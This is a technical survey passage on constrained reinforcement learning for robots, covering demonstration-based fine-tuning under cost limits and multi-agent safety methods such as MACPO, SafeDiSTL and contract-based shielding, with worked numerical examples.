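DAPG, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, adds demonstrations to an on-policy update. It clones the demonstrations and then follows the gradient

Σ ∇log π(a | s) A(s, a) + Σ ∇log π(a | s) w_k

where the first sum covers the agent's latest episodes and the second covers the demonstrations. Ideally, w_k would be the advantage of each demonstrated action under the current policy, but estimating that requires extra episodes or further assumptions. DAPG uses a single weight for all of them:

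w_k = 0.1 × 0.95^k × (largest advantage in the latest episodes)

Here k is the number of updates so far. The demonstrations are probably at least as good as the policy early in training, but not once the policy has caught up, so their weight should fall.

The demonstrations remain useful after cloning because a cloned policy often fails before it reaches the later parts of a task. In the hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it near the nail. The policy could use the recorded swings only after reinforcement learning had improved its grip.

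On four tasks with a simulated 24-joint hand, DAPG reached a 90% success rate after 30 to 55 updates, equivalent to 3.3 to 6.1 hours of robot time. By then, the factor 0.95^k had fallen to 6% to 21% of its starting value, so the demonstrations still had some influence. Learning from scratch took 16 to 98 hours, even with a reward designed to guide it. DAPG also easily beat a method that kept demonstrations in a replay buffer. However, that method used a different base algorithm, which had failed on these tasks by itself, so the result does not show that an imitation term is better than replay.

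In the two-route building, suppose the expert takes the short route with probability 0.4, for a return of 7.6 and an expected cost of 22. A designer adds a permanent penalty of 40(p − 0.4)² to keep the robot close to the expert. The robot then maximises

6 + 4p − 40(p − 0.4)²

and settles at p = 0.45, with a return of 7.8 and a cost of 23.5. It improves on the expert but never reaches the best feasible return of 8. If the penalty fades away, the robot can move to p = 0.5 and earn 8.

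Fading also removes a safety margin. If b is the current weight of the penalty, the robot prefers p = 0.4 + 2/b in the absence of a cost limit. Once b falls below 20, this exceeds 0.5, and a Lagrange multiplier has to hold the robot back. The multiplier it needs is

λ = (4 − 0.2b)/30

which rises from 0 at b = 20 to 0.133 at b = 0. If b shrinks by 5% per update, it falls from 20 to 10 in about 14 updates. A robot whose multiplier was still 0 by then would choose p = 0.6, at a cost of 28. The imitation term should therefore fade slowly enough for the multiplier to keep up. SPACE handles the opposite case, an expert above the limit, by correcting for cost last.

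### Discarding the data

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that offline data are mainly useful briefly, at the start of fine-tuning. They began with policies and critics from offline reinforcement learning, which deliberately gives low values to unfamiliar actions. When they removed the offline data, the success rates of two standard methods on a simulated kitchen task fell to almost zero and did not recover.

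The critic's pessimism explains the collapse. Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state whose true value is 10, but the critic estimates it at −20. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous action is −19.8, so training lowers the critic's estimate for a good action. The error spreads to earlier states, and by the time the critic's estimates recover, the policy has lost what it learned from the data.

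WSRL prevents this with a warm-up. The pretrained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps and fills an empty buffer with its own experience. Ordinary soft actor-critic then updates the policy and critics without any of the old data. WSRL usually learned faster and ended with better performance than methods that kept the old data, including RLPD. The warm-up also worked better than seeding the buffer with the same number of old transitions, because the new transitions match what the agent encounters.

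On a peg-insertion task with a real robot arm, WSRL raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. A system based on RLPD succeeded in none of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. The comparison combines two differences, since only WSRL had a pretrained policy and critic. The 17,000 recorded transitions came from an earlier learning run, not a human expert.

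WSRL's performance still dropped briefly at first in simulation, which could mean extra violations under a cost limit. During the 5,000-step warm-up, the agent also repeats whatever harm the pretrained policy causes. A pessimistic cost critic is more likely to make the policy too cautious, as in the plain warm start that Marvel was designed to improve.

A robot that learns several tasks in sequence may need some of its old data for longer. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last 20 to 100 episodes of each completed task. It uses them to hold the policy close to its earlier behaviour, but trains the critic only on the current task, because so few episodes may not give reliable value estimates. It also permanently penalises the policy for departing from the actions of a larger model tuned on all the demonstrations so far. On real assembly tasks, ACCRUE cut the robot time for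 later tasks by 31% to 68.5% compared with training a new policy and critic each time, and success on earlier tasks stayed at about 97%.

### When the data are better than the policy

RLPD beats WSRL on some tasks and loses to it on others. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple rule to explain this. The designer preserves either the pretrained policy or the recorded episodes, whichever has the higher average return. They tested the rule on 21 datasets with three kinds of pretraining, including behaviour cloning, and ten seeds per setting.

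| Pretrained policy compared with the data | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Methods that preserve the policy win | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | Neither wins | 2 of 8 |
| Clearly worse | Methods that replay the data win | 19 of 23 |

The prediction was the wrong way round in only three of the 63 settings. Most differences in the middle row were small.

Good demonstrations often belong in the last row. When rewards are rare, a policy cloned from a near-expert can fail almost every time, even though the recordings show how to succeed. Discarding the recordings would then lose the more useful of the two. A bad starting policy can also be worse than a random one. In 13 of those 23 settings, the agent did even better when it kept the data but reset its networks to random weights.

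The rule is based only on return, so it could mislead a designer who has a cost limit. In the two-route building, suppose the demonstrations have a return of 7.6 and a cost of 22, while offline training has produced a policy with p = 0.75, a return of 9 and a cost of 32.5. The rule would select the policy, even though its cost exceeds the limit of 25. A constrained version would have to check which options meet the cost limit before comparing their returns.

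### Tests with a cost limit

The tests of DQfD, DAPG, RLPD, WSRL and ACCRUE measured scores or success and imposed no cost limit. The most relevant evidence on cost comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared ways of using recorded data on simulated navigation and running tasks with a cost limit of 20. The table gives the return and cost after 500 policy updates. Marvel refits its critics on the recorded data before fine-tuning, then discards the data. PEX keeps the pretrained policy and uses the critic to choose between its action and the new policy's.

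| Method | BallCircle | BallRun | CarCircle | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 242 / 10.9 | 315 / 5.6 | 115 / 12.7 | 294 / 7.2 |
| Plain warm start | 177 / 18.5 | 132 / 23.0 | 142 / 24.1 | 391 / 16.9 |
| PEX | −4 / 39.9 | −556 / 88.8 | −13 / 142.9 | 153 / 38.8 |
| Marvel | 604 / 19.8 | 307 / 5.5 | 341 / 19.5 | 548 / 18.2 |

Marvel met the cost limit on all four tasks and had by far the highest return on three, though its cost could still spike early in fine-tuning. PEX exceeded the limit on all four, so keeping an old policy available does not make learning safe if the estimates of the critic that chooses between the policies are wrong.

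Chen and colleagues also put the recorded data into the replay buffer of a Lagrangian soft actor-critic. On the same four tasks, its cost went well above the limit. This is only weak evidence against keeping the data, because Marvel also had refitted critics and the dataset combined DSRL recordings with the actions of a random policy. We can therefore infer little from the result about careful expert demonstrations.

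Careful demonstrations would cause a different problem by diluting the costly steps used to train the cost critic. If 2.5% of the agent's own steps incur a cost and none of the demonstration steps do, a batch of 256 from the agent's own data contains 6.4 costly steps on average. RLPD draws half of each batch from demonstrations, which lowers the average to 3.2. Layer normalisation only prevents extreme estimates, so it would not stop the critic from underestimating cost. Demonstrations could make up a large share of the reward critic's training data and a small share of the cost critic's, but this still needs testing.

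No published experiment seems to compare replay, a permanent penalty, a fading penalty and discarding the data under one cost limit, starting each from the same cloned policy, critics and multiplier. Such a test would have to count violations from the first fine-tuning step, including any warm-up. It would also need both safe and unsafe experts, since a permanent penalty could protect the learner if the expert is safe but hold it above the limit if the expert is unsafe.

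## Several agents learning under constraints

When several agents learn in one environment, the cost of one agent's policy depends on what the others do. A warehouse robot that always passes safely through a doorway when alone may collide there once a second robot starts using it. The second robot is still learning, so the first robot's cost estimates go out of date even if its own policy stays the same.

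### Constrained Markov games

The constrained Markov game extends the CMDP to n agents. In each state s, agent i draws an action aⁱ from its own policy πⁱ, and the next state depends on the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The agents choose independently, so the joint policy is the product

π(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s)

In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. The cost limits can take two forms:

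- **Separate limits:** J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i, where Cᵢ is that agent's own cost.
- **A shared limit:** J_C(π) ≤ d for the whole team, for example when three robots carry one payload that must not hit anything.

In both cases the cost depends on the joint policy, so no agent can tell from its own policy alone whether it is feasible.

Suppose two robots each enter a doorway with probability 0.2 and collide if both enter. The collision probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, below the limit of 0.1. Either robot could raise its own probability to 0.5 and stay within the limit if the other's remained at 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If both do so, the collision probability rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 2.5 times the limit, even though each update would be safe on its own.

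### Why independent choices weaken the theory

Independent choices also undermine the zero duality gap that justifies Lagrangian methods. The proof of a zero gap mixes two policies by flipping a coin, but separate agents have no shared coin. Suppose two robots carry a table through the two-route building, each choosing a route, with a cost limit of 25. They earn 10 at a cost of 40 if both take the short route, 6 at a cost of 10 if both take the long one, and nothing at a cost of 10 if they disagree.

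With a shared coin, the two robots take each route half the time and get an average return of 8. Without one, the product of their probabilities of choosing the short route must be at most 0.5, and they waste many episodes by choosing different routes. Their best feasible policy is then to always take the long route, which returns 6. The Lagrangian bound is still 8, so the duality gap is 2. Giving both robots the same random number at the start of each episode would close the gap.

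*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that constrained cooperative learning is computationally intractable in general. Positive results therefore rely on restricting how the agents interact. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two players with opposite rewards (a zero-sum game), where each player's actions affect only its own state. Its algorithm combines optimistic exploration with a Lagrange multiplier. After T episodes, both the regret and the total constraint violation are at most of order √T, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, but early episodes can still violate the constraint.

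### MACPO: updating one agent at a time

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended CPO, the trust-region method that predicts the cost of each update, to cooperative teams with separate limits. Their algorithm, MACPO, builds on an exact way to split up the team's reward advantage. For two agents it is

A(s, a¹, a²) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²)

The first term is the advantage of agent 1's action when agent 2 follows its current policy. The second is the additional advantage of agent 2's action, given agent 1's action.

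Suppose the team at the doorway earns 1 if exactly one robot enters and 0 otherwise. If each robot enters with probability 0.2, the expected reward is 0.32. If robot 1 enters, the expected reward rises to 0.8, an advantage of 0.48, and the same is true of robot 2. But if both enter, the expected reward changes by 0.48 − 0.8 = −0.32, because once robot 1 has entered, robot 2 lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0 by entering too. Adding the two separate advantages would wrongly give a gain of 0.96.

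MACPO updates the agents one after another, in a random order. Each agent maximises its surrogate return given the new policies of the agents already updated, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from its old policy. An agent can always keep its old policy, which scores zero on this objective, so the team's return never falls.

For costs, Gu and colleagues state the bound

J_Cᵢ(π′) ≤ J_Cᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π′ⁱ) + νᵢ Σ_h KL_max(πʰ, π′ʰ)

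where νᵢ = 4γ max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)². Lᵢ is the surrogate change in agent i's cost from its own new policy, Aᵢ is its cost advantage, and KL_max is the largest divergence in any state. The sum runs over all the agents, because any of them can change the states that agent i reaches. Each agent limits its own step so that it does not use up another agent's safety margin.

With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, νᵢ is 39,600. If one agent is 1 unit below its limit, the whole team's divergence can total only about 0.000025 per update.

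### Costs that depend on one agent's action

MACPO's cost functions cᵢ(s, aⁱ) depend on the state and the agent's own action, but not on other agents' actions. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action has only a local effect at first and harms others later. Their example is a car that runs a red light and makes traffic hazardous soon afterwards. The cost functions cannot directly penalize two actions that are dangerous only in combination, so a designer can represent the doorway collision only by attaching a cost to the state that follows it.

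The cost advantage Aᵢ(s, aⁱ) has the same restriction, and this makes the bound invalid. Suppose robot 1 is parked, and robot 2 may drive into it. A hit puts robot 1 in a damaged state with a cost of 1. Robot 1's actions don't affect the risk, so its cost advantage is zero for every action, and both Lᵢ and νᵢ are zero. The bound then implies that robot 1's expected cost cannot rise, even if robot 2 goes from never hitting it to always hitting it.

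The error is in the proof, which applies a single-agent theorem to the joint policy. That theorem needs the cost advantage of the joint action, but the proof uses the advantage of one agent's action, averaged over the others' old policies. Splitting the cost advantage sequentially, like the reward advantage, would fix this. At the doorway, once robot 1 had moved to 0.5, robot 2 would have to stay at 0.2.

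### From the theorem to the practical algorithm

The practical version of MACPO departs further from the theorem. It limits the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, drops the penalties, and uses CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. Each agent checks only that its current cost plus its own surrogate change is within the limit, without the other agents' KL terms. In the walking-robot experiments, each agent had a KL limit of 0.0065, about 260 times the total of 0.000025 calculated above.

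With that limit, two doorway robots that each try to enter as often as they can would both move from 0.2 to about 0.25 and then to 0.3. Each would then calculate that it could go up to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. When both do so, the collision probability is 0.11. Each then calculates that it must come down to 0.1/0.33, or 0.3, and the cycle repeats. The small trust region keeps the violation small but does not stop the robots from reacting to each other's previous policies.

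The theorem also requires a feasible starting policy, but the experiments began with unsafe ones. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out that MACPO with neural networks does not guarantee constraint satisfaction on every trajectory, because of sampling errors and approximations.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the first benchmark

Gu and colleagues also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, a team version of PPO-Lagrangian that updates the agents sequentially, as MACPO does. In the published pseudocode, each agent's multiplier restarts at zero for every update and then changes over a few gradient steps (five in the experiments). A multiplier carried over from earlier policies can lag behind the current one, and restarting avoids this, but five steps may be too few to reach the right value. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem early in training.

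They tested both methods on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. Ant-like robots incur a cost of 1 for each step they spend within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. A running robot called HalfCheetah incurs a cost when within 9 metres of a moving bomb. The main tests covered three types of robot, each divided between agents in three ways, with five random seeds.

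MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started with unsafe policies and quickly brought the cost down to about zero. Three methods that ignore cost, IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, exceeded the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward and beat MAPPO on the Ant tasks. HAPPO had the highest reward throughout. The two constrained methods also kept costs near zero when two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole.

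All the agents in these walking tests control the same body and incur cost for the same event, so, unlike in the doorway example, one agent's safety never conflicts with another's.

### Dividing the blame for a shared cost

When agents share a cost limit, training also has to account for how much of the cost each agent caused. If three robots push a package into an obstacle because of one robot's actions, penalising all three equally may discourage useful actions by the other two. SafeDiSTL instead estimates each agent's influence.

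At each step, the algorithm's cost is the amount by which the violation exceeds the worst so far in the episode, so the costs add up to the episode's worst violation. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 1, 3, 2 and 4 centimetres in four successive steps, the costs are 1, 2, 0 and 1, for a total of 4. To divide the cost among the agents, the algorithm differentiates the violation with respect to every agent's action, through the simulated dynamics of the whole episode. The size of each derivative determines that agent's share. If three agents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the cost is 2, they receive costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. The algorithm uses the undivided cost to update a single Lagrange multiplier.

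Zheng and colleagues compared the methods with six seeds per task. In the transport task, three robots push a package around obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents must stay within communication range of one another on the way to a goal. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team reached the goal without a violation, then the percentage without a violation, whether or not the team reached the goal.

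| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 9.1 | 7.0 / 33.4 | 35.6 / 82.0 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 4.5 / 22.8 | 16.2 / 55.4 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 2.2 / 21.2 | 3.5 / 17.4 |
| Navigation | 0.8 / 0.9 | 4.4 / 31.3 | 32.8 / 56.6 | 43.9 / 54.7 |

SafeDiSTL had the most safe successes on every task, but with three obstacles it still broke the rule in more than four out of five episodes. MACPO failed on transport, though it did much better on walking robots. One possible reason is that SafeDiSTL trains a single network for the whole team, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train one per agent, so each of their networks learns from less data.

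The versions with equal shares avoid this difference because they also used one network. The best of them reached only 5.6% safe success with one obstacle and 12.0% in navigation, which suggests that how the cost is divided matters there. It made little difference in a traffic task, where six controllers admit vehicles to a shared central area that must not become overloaded. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO and cut the time above the limit to 0.3% of MAPPO's. One version with equal shares completed 79% as many trips as MAPPO and cut that time to 0.5%.

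The method ignores the direction of each agent's influence. A robot pulling the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one pushing the package into it. SafeDiSTL also needs differentiable dynamics, or many extra simulator runs to estimate the derivatives, so it is not purely model-free during training, though the trained agents do not need the simulator.

### Agreeing on one price

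If agents interact only through a common budget, they can coordinate by agreeing on the Lagrange multiplier for that budget. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume that each agent's actions affect only its own state, and that rewards and costs add up across agents. This excludes shared workspaces such as the doorway, but it suits buildings that draw power from one grid. It also avoids the table-carrying problem, because no reward or cost depends on two agents' choices matching.

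Each agent trains alone, with the Lagrange multiplier λ as an extra input to its policy, so it learns how to behave at many different prices. Once deployed, it keeps its own copy λⁱ and repeats two updates:

1. It raises λⁱ if its consumption is above an equal share of the limit, c/N, and lowers λⁱ if it is below.
2. It moves λⁱ towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

Suppose two buildings have a joint limit of 10 and meet it exactly, with one using 8 and the other 2. Without the second update, the first building's penalty would keep rising because 8 is more than its equal share of 5. The second update makes this increase and the second building's decrease offset each other.

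In a simulated district with batteries and solar panels, the limit on average grid use was 27% of peak demand. Without communication, the buildings met this limit only by postponing some of their demand indefinitely. When they communicated, unmet demand stabilised. Over ten runs with seven buildings, the method met the limit every time and cost only 0.086% more than a central controller that knew the total consumption. Training two policies, one for each type of building, took 27 minutes, and these policies served up to 1,000 buildings. Making the multiplier λ an input was also important, since only seven of 414 policies trained with fixed multipliers met the grid limit without letting postponed demand grow.

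Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove a bound on the violation that shrinks as the agents communicate more often or have more connections. The bound also depends on how far the average λ is from the best central value. In the seven-building test, the average λ settled at 1.49 and the central controller's λ at 2.11. At the sensitivity they measured, this difference alone allows consumption to exceed the 47 kWh limit by about 37 kWh, though actual consumption was 2 kWh below it. The limit applies to a long-run average, and every λⁱ starts at zero, so consumption can be too high while the prices adjust.

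### Shields built from promises

Preventing collisions may require a rule that holds at every step. A shield enforces such a rule by blocking unsafe actions before an agent takes them. If two robots meet at a doorway, each with its own shield, and neither can rely on the other to wait, both shields must block entry, because entering is unsafe whenever the other robot enters too. This prevents a collision but also keeps both robots from ever getting through.

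Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with promises. If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1's shield can let it enter. A contract contains one promise per agent, written in temporal logic, and the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. Before training, a program checks each candidate contract:

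1. It lists every state in which all the promises still hold.
2. It removes any state where it cannot give each agent at least one permitted action such that every combination of permitted actions leads to a state still on the list.
3. It repeats step 2 until the list stops changing.

If the starting state is still on the list, the contract is safe. Each agent can then choose any of its permitted actions without communicating. Earlier methods let an agent rely only on agents before it in a fixed order, but here the promises can depend on each other because the program checks them all at once.

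Several contracts may pass, so the algorithm tries them in blocks of episodes and favours those with the highest recent team reward. It switches only between episodes, which preserves safety throughout training, a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. At the doorway, this guarantee reduces the average number of entries only slightly. The best independent policy with a collision probability of at most 0.1 averages 1.1 entries, with one robot entering every time and the other 10% of the time. The contract gives 1 entry and no collisions. If the robots had to enter independently with equal probability, the same collision limit would allow an average of only 0.63 entries.

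Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, under the rule that the runner must always have a way back. Ordinary separate shields keep the runner out, since a teammate might step off a plate. With contracts, the teammates commit to staying on the plates, so the runner can go through. In the environments where ordinary shields could be used, teams with contracts earned more reward and approached the performance of a centrally controlled team.

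The guarantee holds only if the model is finite and includes every possible transition, and if each agent can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. The search can also miss the best contract. In the largest environments, it examined up to 12,001 candidates and certified at most 390.

For robots with continuous movement, *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy that sets short-term destinations with a model-based controller that avoids collisions. Policies trained with three agents and three obstacles worked with up to 21 of either, with almost perfect safety rates. When calculating braking distance, the controller also assumes that two robots approaching each other will both brake, which halves the part of the safety margin that depends on speed.

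### Demonstrations for a team

Demonstrations are harder to use with a team because safe behaviour depends on who else is present. Suppose an expert demonstrates the doorway task alone and enters every time without colliding. Two clones of that expert would collide every time because both would enter. A designer who warm-starts a team with such clones therefore has to measure their constraint cost together, since each clone's cost would be zero if it were tested alone.

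Joint demonstrations avoid this problem, but they usually need one person per agent, and a change in the number or type of agents requires new recordings. Agents that learn from them also depend on particular partners. If robot 1 always goes first in the recordings, its clone works with a clone of robot 2, which learned to wait. Two clones of robot 1 would collide, and two clones of robot 2 would wait forever.

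*Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) uses separate recordings of each agent doing its own part of the task. Its algorithm, PegMARL, trains two classifiers per agent. One estimates whether the agent's action resembles the demonstration, and the other whether the action has the same result as in the demonstration. If a teammate blocks the agent's way, the agent doesn't reach the expected next position, so PegMARL gives less weight to imitation at that point. The agents have to learn to cooperate from the shared task reward.

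Yu and colleagues report that PegMARL learned faster and scaled better than existing methods in grid worlds and simple continuous environments, even with imperfect demonstrations. But its objective contains no safety cost. PegMARL's second classifier detects a teammate's effect only if the agent's own movement changes, so it could miss a manoeuvre that goes as planned for one robot but forces another off course.

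Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let one person demonstrate cooperation by controlling a single robot at a time. The other robots follow their current cloned policies, and the person switches robots after each round. The recordings therefore show how to react to real teammates. On a physical team, early rounds could be risky because the person steers only one robot while poorly trained policies control the rest.

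Their algorithm, IBMARL, then improves on the clones by reinforcement learning. At each step, every robot has two candidate actions, one from its clone and one from its new policy. Critics use information from the whole team to score all 2^N combinations for N robots, or eight for three robots, and the algorithm usually picks one of the highest-scoring. The new policy also learns to imitate the clone, but mainly where the critics score the clone's action higher. After training, each robot uses only its new policy.

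IBMARL outperformed the clones on all four simulated tasks. It was the only method to do so on two of them, and on the other two it did so 2.6 to 4.2 times faster than other demonstration-based methods. It also beat the demonstrator on two of the four tasks. When a real person demonstrated one of the tasks, IBMARL overtook the clones more than twice as fast as the best alternative. Like Yu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues optimise only reward, with no cost limit.

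None of these multi-agent methods combines demonstrations with cost or safety limits. PegMARL and IBMARL use demonstrations, while MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, SafeDiSTL, the consensus method and contract shielding enforce limits. IBMARL could be the easiest to extend, since a team cost critic could reject dangerous combinations of actions before the robots act. At the doorway, it could let one robot enter while the other follows its cloned policy and waits. But the critics are absent after training, so the separate policies would have to learn to coordinate without them. The payload-pushing task would be a natural test, because IBMARL has already learned it from demonstrations and SafeDiSTL has learned a similar version with obstacles and a safety limit.
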